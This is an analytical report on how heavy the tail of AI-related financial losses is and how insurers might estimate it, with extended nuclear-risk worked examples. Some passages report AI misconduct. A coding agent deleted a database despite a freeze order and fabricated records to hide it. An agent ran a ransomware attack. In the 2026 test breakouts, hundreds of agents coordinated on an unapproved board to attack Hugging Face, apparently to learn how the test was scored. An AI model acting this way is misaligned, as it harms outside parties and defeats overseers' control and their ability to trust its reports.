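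Classification errors distort the count of severe incidents the most because minor incidents are much more numerous. In a record of 1,000 minor incidents and 10 severe ones, misclassifying 1% of the minor ones as severe doubles the recorded number of severe incidents.

### What the Gini study measured

Giudici and colleagues used a copy of the tracker from 10 June 2026, when it listed ten kinds of harm. For each kind, every incident had separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description. They calculated two types of index from these 30 ratings.

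The first, AIH, is higher when more incidents have high ratings. It is the area under a curve that plots the rank of each level against the share of incidents up to that level. With six levels, from 0 to 5, the area works out as

AIH = (average rating + 0.5) / 6

so a harm that every incident had at level 1 would score 0.25. Giudici and colleagues present AIH as a way to avoid assuming that the levels are evenly spaced, but an average of the ratings makes exactly that assumption.

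The second sort extends the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and near 1 when one person has nearly everything. For each kind of harm, they counted the incidents at each of the levels from 1 to 5 and measured how unequal the counts were:

R = [1 / (2dn²)] Σᵢ Σⱼ √( Σₛ (aᵢₛ − aⱼₛ)² / āₛ² )

Here aᵢₛ is the number of incidents at level i for rating type s (direct, indirect or inferred), āₛ is the average count for that type, n = 5 and d = 3. The table also gives a second Gini-type index they calculated from the same counts.

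| Kind of harm | AIH (direct) | R | Second Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 0.250 | 0.461 | 0.658 |
| Infrastructure | 0.251 | 0.459 | 0.656 |
| Property | 0.260 | 0.450 | 0.643 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 0.438 | 0.626 |
| Democracy | 0.274 | 0.420 | 0.600 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 0.391 | 0.542 |
| Differential treatment | 0.305 | 0.387 | 0.554 |
| Privacy | 0.311 | 0.378 | 0.537 |
| Civil rights | 0.316 | 0.370 | 0.525 |
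| Malicious content | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.499 |

Environmental harm ranks first on R because almost no incident involved any. R would be 4√3/15, or 0.462, if every incident had the same rating, and its value for environmental harm is 0.461. The MIT AI Risk Initiative confirms that only one incident has a direct environmental rating above 1. R would be just as high if every incident had been an environmental catastrophe, because it does not depend on which level the incidents share.

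Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index value does not by itself mean greater severity, but they suggest that the top five categories may deserve closer examination when governments and companies set priorities. The index does not support that suggestion for environmental and infrastructure harm.

Even a Gini index of actual dollar losses would not distinguish a thin tail from a heavy one. The index is 0.5 for any exponential distribution and 1/(2α − 1) for a Pareto distribution with α above 1, which is also 0.5 when α = 1.5. Technologies A and B from the start of this report therefore have the same Gini index, although a loss above $1 billion is about 130 times as likely in B.

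### AI investment and losses at US banks

Bank supervisors have a nearly complete list of losses in dollars, which the incident databases lack. In *AI and Operational Losses*, McLemore and Mihov (2025) used confidential reports to the Federal Reserve from 36 large US banking groups between 2010 and 2018. The reports list 259,408 operational losses of at least $20,000 each, from causes such as fraud, lawsuits and system failures. McLemore and Mihov measured each bank's AI investment by the share of its employees whose résumés showed AI skills.

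Banks with a larger share of AI staff lost more. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 24% higher losses, or about $12 million a quarter for the median bank. The extra losses came from external fraud, system failures, and dealings with clients, such as selling unsuitable products.

Banks with heavy losses might have hired AI staff in response, or something else might have caused both the losses and the hiring. To test this, McLemore and Mihov looked at which banks already had many graduates of universities strong in AI research on staff in 2010, before most companies wanted AI specialists. Those banks could hire AI specialists more easily later, and they also had higher losses. This supports a causal link, though with only 36 banks, it is hard to rule out other differences between them as the cause. Losses rose about a year after a bank expanded its AI staff,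 and then the effect faded, which looks more like early difficulties than a permanent rise in risk.

McLemore and Mihov also counted "tail events", meaning losses in the top 10%, 5% or 1% relative to a bank's assets. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI staff was associated with 22% to 30% more of them. This doesn't show that the tail became heavier. If losses of every size become 25% more frequent, so do tail events, and α stays the same. A heavier tail would increase the number of top 1% losses by a larger percentage than the number of top 10% losses. Even if this effect explained the whole gap between 22% and 30%, α would fall by only about 3% in a power-law tail.

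The data also don't identify which losses AI caused, and they end before banks began to use large language models. Banks' operational losses generally have very heavy tails, and McLemore and Mihov report that a few catastrophic events account for much of the total. It is unknown whether the AI-related losses are distributed the same way.

### What one insurer has seen

The corporate insurer Allianz Commercial published a report on AI claims in November 2026. According to IT-Online, the insurer is following claims worth millions of euros. Some are for vehicle accidents that claimants blame on defective AI safety systems, and others come from shareholders who accuse executives of misleading them about AI. Allianz Commercial estimates that these cases could easily cost the insurance industry about $100 million in total. Based on current claims, AI would not be among the top 20 causes of loss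 for commercial insurers.

The report sorts losses into four categories:

- direct losses, where the AI system's own error is the main cause, such as bad advice that costs a client money
- related losses, where AI matters but the loss arises from something wider, such as a company exaggerating what its AI can do
- accelerated losses, where criminals use AI for fraud or cyberattacks
- dependency losses, where something else starts the trouble but reliance on AI makes it last longer or cost more.

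Allianz says the confirmed claims are "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg", because insurers often record AI losses as cyber, product liability or crime claims. An insurer has a commercial reason to stress hidden risks, but the point about record-keeping is sound. The published figures are only totals and rough sizes, so they are not enough to estimate α either.

### How the inclusion rule changes the largest losses

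Without a proper loss record, the best substitute is a list of well-known cases. The amounts below come from company accounts, courts, police and regulators, except the copyright settlement figure, which comes from *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026).

| Case | Amount | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018–2019 | about $20 billion | Flight software that followed fixed rules |
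| Anthropic's settlement with authors, 2025 | $1.5 billion | Developer used pirated books |
| Meta's settlement with Texas, 2024 | $1.4 billion | Face recognition without consent |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | $460 million | Faulty trading software |
| Zillow's write-down on houses, 2021 | $304 million | Forecasts of house prices were too high |
| Jury award against Tesla, 2025 | $243 million | Driver-assistance system in a fatal crash |
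| Fraud against the engineering firm Arup, 2024 | about $25 million | Criminals faked colleagues on a video call |

The 737 MAX crashes are the third entry in the AIID. The aircraft's software followed rules that engineers had written and did not learn from data. The same is true of Knight Capital's trading program, which sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes. McLemore and Mihov use Knight as an example of how fast automated systems can turn a small error into a disaster. The comparison is fair, but a strict definition of AI would exclude both cases.

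The Anthropic and Meta payments raise a different difficulty. They involve real AI systems, but the companies paid because of how they had obtained or used data, not because anything malfunctioned. An insurer that covers AI developers would count such payments, but an engineer studying failures would not.

The choice matters a great deal. The next table applies the estimator of α to the cases above $200 million under three different rules.

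| Rule | Cases | Largest loss | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any automated system | 6 | $20 billion | 0.60 |
| Only systems that learn from data | 4 | $1.5 billion | 0.87 |
| Only failures of systems that learn from data | 2 | $304 million | 3.3 |

None of these values is a usable estimate, because famous cases are a biased sample and two to six losses are far too few. But changing the inclusion rule alone can turn a fitted tail with an infinite mean into one with a finite variance. Given a loss above $200 million, the chance that it exceeds $20 billion is 6% under the first rule, 2% under the second and about 3 in 10 million under the third.

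The size of a loss from automated trading also depends on how the analyst counts it. One of the AI Incident Database's examples of an incident is a "flash crash" in which billions of dollars change hands. The traders who sold at the bottom lost money, but others gained the same amount. A flash crash could therefore rank as the largest loss in the records if the analyst counts gross transfers, but it might not appear at all if gains are subtracted from losses.

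With deepfake fraud, it is hard to decide what counts as one event. The Arup fraud is small compared with the other entries on this list, but fraud and manipulation make up the great majority of the tracker's incidents involving malicious actors, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. If one gang uses the same tool to cheat a thousand victims, an analyst could record a thousand small losses or one large one, but an insurer that covers many of the victims would care about the total.

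### The Minab school strike

The largest death tolls depend just as much on attribution. The two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The next largest toll is from the strike on the primary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, during US air strikes on Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, recorded at least 157 people killed, most of them children. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* lists at least 150 deaths, and two of the OECD's entries list 165–180 and over 175.

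Sources disagree far more about AI's role. US forces used Palantir's targeting system Maven, which reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. One OECD entry attributes fault to Maven's recommendations, and another describes a fatal targeting error by Claude. Both summaries are AI-generated. According to Military Times, former military officials blamed people who had given Maven out-of-date information. The AI Incident Database also mentions possible reliance on outdated target data.

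These explanations are compatible. Stale data could have put the school on the target list, and the speed of the system could have left too little time for anyone to notice. The OECD describes Maven as generating over 1,000 strike options on the first day. If planners would have hit the same coordinates without the system, AI caused none of the deaths, but if a slower process would have caught the mistake, AI contributed to all of them. No public evidence establishes which is true. As of June 2026, according to Airwars, the US had not officially admitted harming civilians.

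An analyst therefore has to report results both with and without Minab. If a strict definition also excludes the 737 MAX, the best-known remaining fatal cases are road accidents, such as the 2016 crash that killed a Tesla driver and the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Each killed one person. The record would then look thin-tailed, mainly because the definition had removed the two worst events.

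### Which way the biases push an estimate

**Press selection.** Journalists are more likely to report large losses than small ones, which makes the tail look heavier than it is. If the chance of recording a loss of size x is proportional to x^γ, a true tail exponent of α appears as α − γ. Suppose the chance doubles with each tenfold increase in the loss, from 5% at $100,000 to 80% at $1 billion. Then γ is 0.30, and a true α of 1.2 would appear as 0.9, making a finite mean loss look infinite.

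But the press also misses some large losses, which has the opposite effect. McLemore and Mihov note that public sources often leave out major operational losses at banks. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) reviews 133 AIID incidents from 2025, of which 61% were misuse. It finds few cases of bias or of models degrading over time, and suggests that companies often don't disclose them.

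The largest legal losses take years to settle, so they are missing from the most recent part of any record. The crash behind the Tesla award happened in 2019, six years before the verdict. IT-Online reports 22 AI-related securities class actions in the US by August 2026, against 16 in all of 2025, and nobody yet knows what most of them will cost. Leaving out such cases, or entering them at an early low estimate, makes the tail look thinner than it is.

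**Unattributed losses.** When an insurer files an AI loss under "cyber" or "crime", the count of AI incidents is too low. The effect on α depends on which losses are missing. Investigators look harder at large losses, so they are more likely to discover that AI played a part in them. The missing losses would then be mostly small, and the tail would look too heavy. The tail would look too thin if companies settled their most embarrassing cases in private. Attributing a whole loss to AI when it contributed only a little also makes the tail look too heavy, if this happens mainly with the most famous disasters.

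IT-Online quotes MIT figures of 179 AI incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025. People also used AI far more in 2025, so the counts don't show whether each use became more dangerous. To find out, insurers would need a direct measure of use, such as the number of requests to a model, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends.

Growth in the number of incidents does not by itself bias the estimate of α, but it makes larger losses more likely. If α is 0.7 and the distribution of losses stays the same, 2.5 times as many incidents in a year would make that year's typical worst loss nearly four times as large.

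The distribution has probably changed as well. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that the share of incidents involving fraud and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to weak or unreliable systems fell. A fit to the pooled record would therefore mix a period when incidents more often came from unreliable software with one when they more often came from criminals using capable tools. If companies also give newer systems control over more money or equipment, including the older incidents will make the tail look thinner than it now is.

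## Judging the tail of AI losses without enough data

Insurers and regulators can't yet estimate how heavy the tail of AI losses is by fitting a distribution to past losses, because the record is too short. They have to estimate it from the causes of AI failures, a comparison with another technology, a scenario or a theoretical model. Each of these depends on assumptions that the existing record can barely test.

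### Causes that would make the tail heavy

Many companies depend on the same few AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, and three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with the publicly stated scope of 26 insurance products and exclusions. It concludes that the clearest new problem for insurers is dependence on a few foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build their products.

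Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of an AI error that costs $1 million. If the errors are independent, they cost about $100 million in a typical year, and the total passes $150 million about once in a million years. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance per year that a faulty update from one provider causes the same error at all 3,000 of its customers. The average yearly total rises by only 30%, but losses exceed $3 billion in about one year in a hundred.

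This accumulation does not by itself produce a power law, because a provider's failure cannot cost more than its customers stand to lose. A power law would also require failures to vary widely in how many customers they reach, as cyber events have.

A provider can change the behaviour of every copy of a model at once, which no employer can do with its staff. In 2025 OpenAI made its model GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the update a week later because many users found it sycophantic. Spreading work across several providers may help less than it seems. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning from the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that losses can spread even when clients use different providers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests this could happen if, for example, the same attack worked on every major model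 or one court ruling expanded the liability of all AI users.

Agents, which take actions with little or no supervision, can also do more damage than chatbots. When an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, the airline had to honour it. A Replit coding agent deleted a working database despite an instruction to freeze all changes, and made up about 4,000 records to cover the loss. The damage from one mistake depends on what the system can access, and companies are connecting agents to payments, software and machinery.

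Criminals can use the same abilities. In *Agentic AI and the law*, Artzt and deVadoss describe what the security firm Sysdig believes to be the first ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. The agent got in through a flaw that already had a fix and passwords nobody had changed. It encrypted and destroyed a database but did not keep the key, so paying a ransom could not have recovered the data. They point out that an attacker could cheaply repeat such an attack against thousands of targets with the same weakness.

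### Causes that would keep it thin

Most AI errors may be small and unconnected. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, the insurance economist Martin Eling thinks insurers can manage operational errors that have clear causes and limited losses. He also found that the rate of physical harm in the OECD's incident data was more than twice as high for systems without human oversight as for fully supervised ones. This comparison doesn't show that the lack of oversight caused the difference, since unsupervised systems may do more dangerous work, such as driving.

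Even if oversight prevents harm, it makes the tail thinner only if people catch large errors more often than small ones. They probably do when the error is a single strange $10 million payment, but they may not when it is a plausible mistake that an agent repeats thousands of times.

Limits on what a system may do have a similar weakness. An agent might make a million payments a year, none above $1,000, and get 1 in 10,000 wrong. If the errors are independent, they would cost about $100,000 a year at most. But if a fault sends every payment to the wrong account, the same limit allows a loss of up to $1 billion a year. A cap on each action works well only if something also stops the agent when errors accumulate.

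Providers and their customers have some protection against shared failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, that most developers keep a backup with another provider, and that rapid updates remove many flaws before anyone exploits them. Attacks that could disable agents everywhere have so far appeared only in research demonstrations, and none has caused a major loss. But a backup helps only when a company knows something is wrong, and a failing agent often keeps producing plausible but wrong results.

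Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* argues that most AI events could be severe without being catastrophic. That is probably right, but it isn't evidence for a thin tail, because most events in a heavy-tailed record are not catastrophic either. A thin tail is a reasonable assumption for a single system with firm limits on its total losses, but much harder to defend for failures at shared suppliers and for deliberate misuse, where one cause can produce many victims.

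### Incidents per use and the worst losses

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026) reports that AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, while the worst losses appear to be growing. The 80% figure comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents.

AIUC built an incident index and a usage index, both set to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages four series: generative-AI entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and one series each from OpenAI and Anthropic, which include moderation actions and banned accounts. The usage index averages the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text that models process, and companies' spending on access to models, which counts twice. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents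 relative to usage had fallen to 3.77/19.26, or about 20% of the 2023 level.

AIUC then recalculated the ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two series each time, and it fell in 44 of them. With one series left out, the ratio ended between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. These versions share most of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 44 independent results would be. The ratio rose sharply in the one version that excluded both the incident database and the lawsuits and so used only the companies' own disclosures, partly because some 2023 figures were missing.

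The only comparison within a single company shows much less improvement than an 80% fall over two years, which would be about 55% a year. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so incidents per message fell by about 12%. OpenAI may have found more violations because it looked harder, which would hide some of the real improvement.

AIUC acknowledges that three yearly figures are too few to establish a trend, and that the incident index mixes actual harm with harm that companies prevented or plaintiffs allege. AIUC also suspects that the press covers a smaller share of incidents as AI becomes routine. If so, the true improvement is smaller than the database suggests.

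The evidence for growing losses is a series of cases, starting with a dispute over Air Canada's refund policy. In a later case, the solar company Wolf River Electric sued over false statements in Google's AI search summaries and wants at least $110 million, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). More recent wrongful-death suits could each settle for millions or tens of millions. These cases are selected, and the amounts are mostly claims or guesses. Knight Capital's trading loss in 2012 was larger than any of them, so the upward trend also depends on leaving out older kinds of automation.

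Larger record losses would not show that the tail had become heavier, because the growth in incidents could produce them by itself. AIUC says that the fall in incidents per use gives no information about the distribution of losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says a heavy tail could develop if companies make little effort to control extreme risks.

Its contributors include staff of AIUC and of the insurers QBE and Generali, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, though they do not all endorse every claim. PYMNTS, relaying a *Financial Times* report, writes that some industry figures call the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new insurance. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani replied that businesses cannot adopt AI unless they know someone has quantified and managed the risk. His reply explains why companies might want insurance, but it doesn't show that large losses are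 likely. A seller of AI insurance benefits from both findings, since a falling incident rate makes the business look profitable and growing losses give customers a reason to buy. That is a good reason to check the index carefully, and AIUC published enough detail for some checks.

### One event, several policies

*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson, RAND, 2026) identifies five mechanisms through which AI could cause losses to accumulate across different lines of insurance. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports that Romanosky and Robinson studied insurers' filings, identified the insurers that exclude AI, and concluded by elimination that most insurers have not declared a position on AI losses.

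When policies don't mention AI, the tail is harder to judge because an insurer may have to pay for AI losses that it never counted. National Law Review's *Rogue AI* points out that if an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, the victims could claim under cyber, product liability and professional liability policies at once. An insurer that files these claims separately would record several moderate losses instead of one large one.

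An insurer can use a list of mechanisms to look for accumulation, but not to estimate a frequency or a value of α. Romanosky also contributed to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, so the two publications are not fully independent.

### Borrowing a loss distribution

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes starting with a known distribution from a similar process. If a warehouse replaces its picking process with AI-driven robots, for example, an analyst could use data from older robots to describe ordinary failures. To allow for new kinds of failure, the analyst assumes that a small share ε of outcomes comes from a generalized Pareto distribution instead. The survival function becomes

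S(x) = (1 − ε) S₀(x) + ε (1 + ξx/β)^(−1/ξ)

where S₀ is the borrowed survival function, β is the scale of the extreme losses and ξ is their shape, with α = 1/ξ. Perrier suggests that experts choose ε and ξ until there are enough data to adjust them.

The table shows how much those choices matter if ordinary losses are exponential with a mean of $1 million and β is $10 million.

| ξ | α | Chance of a loss above $1 billion, ε = 0.1% | Chance of a loss above $1 billion, ε = 1% | Mean loss, ε = 1% |
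|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 in 4 billion | 1 in 400 million | $1.1 million |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 in 2.6 million | 1 in 260,000 | $1.2 million |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1 in 240,000 | 1 in 24,000 | $1.5 million |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 1 in 48,000 | 1 in 4,800 | Infinite |

The borrowed distribution contributes almost nothing to the chance of a $1 billion loss, so the estimate comes almost entirely from the expert guesses. A tenfold increase in ε makes such a loss ten times as likely. Raising ξ from 0.2 to 0.5 makes it about 1,600 times as likely but raises the mean loss by only 7%.

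Data would correct these guesses slowly. With ε at 1%, a record of 100 incidents has a 37% chance of containing no extreme loss, and a record of 1,000 would contain about ten. Even if the analyst could identify those ten, an estimate of ξ based on them would have a standard error of nearly 0.5 if the true value were 0.5, too large to distinguish 0.2 from 0.8. Perrier also describes starting with the older system's distribution unchanged and refitting it as AI data arrive. But nearly all the new data would come from ordinary failures, so the fit would improve last in the tail.

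The analyst also has to choose which technology's α to use for AI. With the α of 0.73 from the costliest nuclear events, 3.5% of losses that reach a given size exceed 100 times that size. With the α of 1.06 from one cyber-loss database, 0.8% do. Cyber losses look like the better match for attacks and supplier failures, but Eling stresses that AI can also cause harm without being attacked.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that insurers can judge AI losses with little data. It cites nuclear insurers, who it says priced accidents with remarkable accuracy in the 1970s despite having few to study, and it attributes this to their inspections and engineering staff. But under the US system, private insurers cover only the first layer of a nuclear accident's cost, now about $500 million, so they can price that layer well without knowing much about the losses above it.

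### Building a scenario

A scenario estimates the size of one imagined event from a chain of assumptions. For example, *AI Catastrophe Risk*, written by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum for the risk-modelling firm CyberCube, sorts possible AI catastrophes into six families.

Suppose a million firms use AI agents, 30% of them rely on one provider, and half of those have no working backup. If the provider goes down for two days and each firm without a backup loses $10,000 a day, the total is $3 billion. If the model keeps running but gives subtly wrong answers for 30 days, the backups don't help because nobody knows to switch. All 300,000 firms then lose $10,000 a day, and the total is $90 billion. Faster detection would therefore reduce this loss far more than extra backups would.

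The totals are very uncertain. If each of the five numbers in the first calculation could independently be wrong by a factor of 3, their product could be wrong by a factor of about 12. If that range covers the middle 90% of a lognormal distribution, the mean loss is three times the median.

A scenario also has no return period unless the analyst adds one. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* cites specialist insurers who put the largest AI companies' potential legal liabilities at tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Without a probability for each amount, an analyst cannot tell from these figures whether the tail is thin or heavy.

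### Deriving a heavy tail from a threshold

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to derive the tail from theory. In the model, some property of an AI system or its surroundings, such as its computing power or the intensity of attacks on it, varies randomly. Call this property z. Below a critical value c, the system stays in a safe state and causes no loss. Above c, it moves to a dangerous state, and the loss Y depends on z. (Perrier writes α for z.)

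The model can produce a heavy tail in two ways. The loss might grow without limit as z gets closer to the threshold from above:

Y = K(z − c)^(−q)

where K and q are positive constants. For the loss to exceed y, z must then lie within (K/y)^(1/q) of the threshold. If z is spread roughly evenly in that region, the probability is proportional to y^(−1/q), which is a power law with α = 1/q. The conclusion depends on the loss having no limit at the threshold, and real losses follow such a power law only up to some maximum.

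Alternatively, the loss might grow as z moves further past the threshold:

Y = K(z − c)^h

with h positive. The tail of the loss then depends on the tail of z. If z has a power-law tail with exponent a, the loss has one with α = a/h. If z has an exponential tail, the loss is heavy-tailed only when h is above 1, and even then it is not a power law. If z has a maximum, so does the loss.

Perrier's worked example of this second case is a fold, a standard model of sudden change. The system's state grows as the square root of z − c. If the loss is proportional to the state, then h is 0.5, and an exponentially distributed z would give a thin tail. Crossing a threshold is therefore not enough to make losses heavy-tailed.

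The main theorem also wrongly treats the chance of a very large loss as approaching the chance of crossing the threshold. This is impossible for finite losses, because the chance of a loss above y falls to zero as y grows, while the chance of a crossing stays the same. A weaker result does hold: a large loss cannot be more likely than a crossing, because it requires one. Engineers could use this to limit the risk if they knew what to measure, but Perrier says that what z represents is still debated.

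### The 2026 break-ins as near misses

In 2026, AI agents from several leading developers got out of their test environments and into real computer systems. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated a July attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), it found that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another were using an unapproved message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

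*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, August 2026) and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026) reported similar cases.

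These events weaken the argument that limits on AI systems will keep losses small. The number of seats on an aircraft is a physical limit, but one wrong setting can remove the boundary of a test environment. The Hugging Face attack also shows that hundreds of agents can go wrong together.

The known damage was far smaller than such access could have allowed. METR concluded that the OpenAI agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, which did not require them to destroy anything. Most hijackers before 2001 likewise had no reason to kill their passengers. The small losses may therefore reflect the agents' goals rather than the limits of what they could do. The agent in the Sysdig case, however, did destroy its victim's data.

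Nuclear analysts would treat such events as precursors. There were at least seven, counting Google's three break-ins as one. If each had a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion loss, together they would count as 0.07 of such a loss. If each had a 10% chance, they would count as 0.7. Nuclear analysts take these probabilities from detailed models of a plant, but for AI agents they would be little more than guesses.

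The break-ins are also weak evidence of how often ordinary agents would do the same, because they happened in tests of hacking ability. Their final cost is unknown. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

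## How the choice of tail changes a risk estimate

An analyst can estimate yearly losses from the rate of accidents and the distribution of their sizes. The choice of tail for that distribution can change the estimate more than a hundredfold, even if the accident rate and the size of a typical accident stay the same.

This example uses the worldwide nuclear record described earlier, taken as one event a year that costs at least $20 million, with a median cost of about $71 million. An exponential curve and a Pareto curve with α = 0.55 can both match those figures.

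### The compound Poisson model

The usual way to combine frequency and severity is a compound Poisson model. The loss in one year is

Y = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

where the number of events N follows a Poisson distribution with an average of λ, and each loss X comes independently from the same distribution. With λ = 1, there is no event at all in 37% of years.

To find the distribution of Y, the analyst can simulate it: draw a number of events, draw a size for each, add them up, and repeat. Wheatley and colleagues did this for 5 million simulated years. Some results need only a formula. The expected yearly loss is λ times the mean of X, and the variance is λ times the mean of X². The return period of a loss of at least x is

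T = 1 / (λ S(x))

and the chance of at least one such loss within t years is 1 − e^(−t/T).

The model assumes that events don't influence one another and that their sizes don't depend on how many occur in a year. Hofert and Wüthrich found no evidence against either assumption in the nuclear record. They also found almost no correlation (−0.08) between the number of accidents in a year and the year's total loss. This is unsurprising if the tail is heavy, because one giant loss can outweigh many ordinary ones. If the tail were thin, the total should rise with the number of accidents.

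### The expected yearly loss

For the exponential curve, losses start at $20 million and exceed it by $73 million on average, so the expected yearly loss is $93 million. For the Pareto curve it is infinite unless the analyst sets an upper limit H. With truncation at H and a minimum loss L, the mean loss per event is

α/(1 − α) × (H^(1−α) − L^(1−α)) / (L^(−α) − H^(−α))

The last column of the table divides the result among the 388 reactors that Wheatley and colleagues counted.

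| Tail | Upper limit | Expected yearly loss | Per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | None | $93 million | $0.24 million |
| Pareto, α = 0.55 | $166 billion (Fukushima) | $1.4 billion | $3.6 million |
| Pareto, α = 0.55 | $1.66 trillion | $4.0 billion | $10 million |
| Pareto, α = 0.55 | $16.6 trillion | $11 billion | $29 million |
| Pareto, α = 0.55 | None | Infinite | Infinite |

Raising the limit tenfold multiplies the expected loss by about 10^0.45, or 2.8. The record gives almost no information about the limit, so an estimate of $1.4 billion depends mostly on the assumption that nothing worse than Fukushima can happen.

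Wheatley and colleagues' text gives slightly different figures for the two lower limits, $1.5 billion and $5.5 billion. These come from their alternative model, in which α drops to 0.4 for losses above $1.1 billion to allow for dragon-kings. Recalculating the two rows of their results table shows that the labels are swapped.

They compare the $1.5 billion with the cost of building a large nuclear plant, implying that the industry would lose about one plant's value a year. That comparison overstates the loss, because recent large reactors in the United States and Europe have cost more than $10 billion each. At those prices, the industry would lose a plant's value each year only if the worst possible accident were about a hundred times as costly as Fukushima.

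Even when the mean is finite, a typical year costs far less. With the limit at $166 billion, the median year costs about $45 million, and only about one year in ten costs more than the mean of $1.4 billion. The standard deviation is about $8.5 billion, so an average over 50 years would have a standard error of $1.2 billion, nearly as large as the mean. Fifty years of records would therefore be too few to check the estimate.

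### The return period of a Fukushima-sized loss

Under the exponential curve, a $166 billion loss is practically impossible, since its return period in years is a number with almost a thousand digits. Even a $1 billion loss would happen about once in 700,000 years, compared with once every nine years under the Pareto curve.

Under a power law, the risk estimate also depends on the value of α. A loss of $166 billion is about 8,300 times the $20 million threshold, so at one event a year above the threshold, the return period is 8,300^α years. This is about 90 years if α is 0.5, 140 years if it is 0.55 and 550 years if it is 0.7. Each increase of 0.1 in α multiplies the return period by about 2.5.

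Published values of α differ by more than that, and sampling error alone has a similar effect. The estimate of 0.55 is based on 59 losses, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.69, which gives return periods from 40 to 500 years. The event rate matters much less, since the range Wheatley and colleagues recommend for it changes the return period by a factor of only 1.5.

The 2015 preprint's own headline figure for the return period of a Fukushima-sized loss is 75 years. This figure uses the top of the preprint's range for the rate, 1.16 events a year, and includes the dragon-king layer. Without that layer, the same rate gives about 120 years. The preprint also gives a 50% chance of a Fukushima-sized loss within 50 years, which is consistent with the 75-year figure because the time needed for a 50% chance is 0.69 times the return period.

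The published formula for the probability of at least one event, e^(−t/T), actually gives the probability of no event. The correct formula is 1 − e^(−t/T). The error doesn't affect the 50% figures, because both probabilities are then one half, but over a full return period the published formula gives 37% instead of the correct 63%.

In a summary of their 2016 article, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette give a 50% chance of a loss at least as large as Fukushima's every 60 to 150 years. This corresponds to a return period of about 87 to 216 years, or an α between 0.50 and 0.60 in the example here. The later estimate is less alarming than the earlier one, but it also leaves out much of the uncertainty about α.

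Engineering studies give far longer return periods. Hofert and Wüthrich cite a 1998 study of the Swiss plant Mühleberg that put the yearly chance of a loss above $10 billion at about 1 in 10 million. Their own estimate for an average plant is about 3 in 100,000, 300 times as high. Mühleberg may have been safer than average, but probably not by that much.

### Capital and premiums

An insurer must hold enough capital to pay claims in a very bad year. If one insurer covered every nuclear loss in the example and wanted to be able to pay all claims in 99 years out of 100, it would need about $510 million under the exponential curve and about $87 billion under the Pareto curve.

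If a regulator then raises the standard to 999 years out of 1,000, the exponential figure rises by about half, to $750 million, while the Pareto figure rises 66-fold, to $5.7 trillion, more than any insurer could hold.

Published estimates of the one-in-a-hundred-year loss vary widely too. Hofert and Wüthrich put it at $20 billion for the whole world. Wheatley and colleagues estimate $54 billion to $116 billion with a plain Pareto distribution, depending on the event rate, and $121 billion to $332 billion when they add the dragon-king layer. The highest figure is about 17 times the lowest, even though both groups used versions of the same list.

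Capital also raises the premium, because investors want a return for putting their money at risk. For the Pareto tail with a limit of $1.66 trillion, the expected loss is $4 billion a year, and the capital needed to survive 99 years in 100 is about $63 billion. If investors want 8% a year, the capital adds another $5 billion to the premium, more than the expected claims. For the exponential tail, the same calculation adds about $40 million to an expected loss of $93 million.

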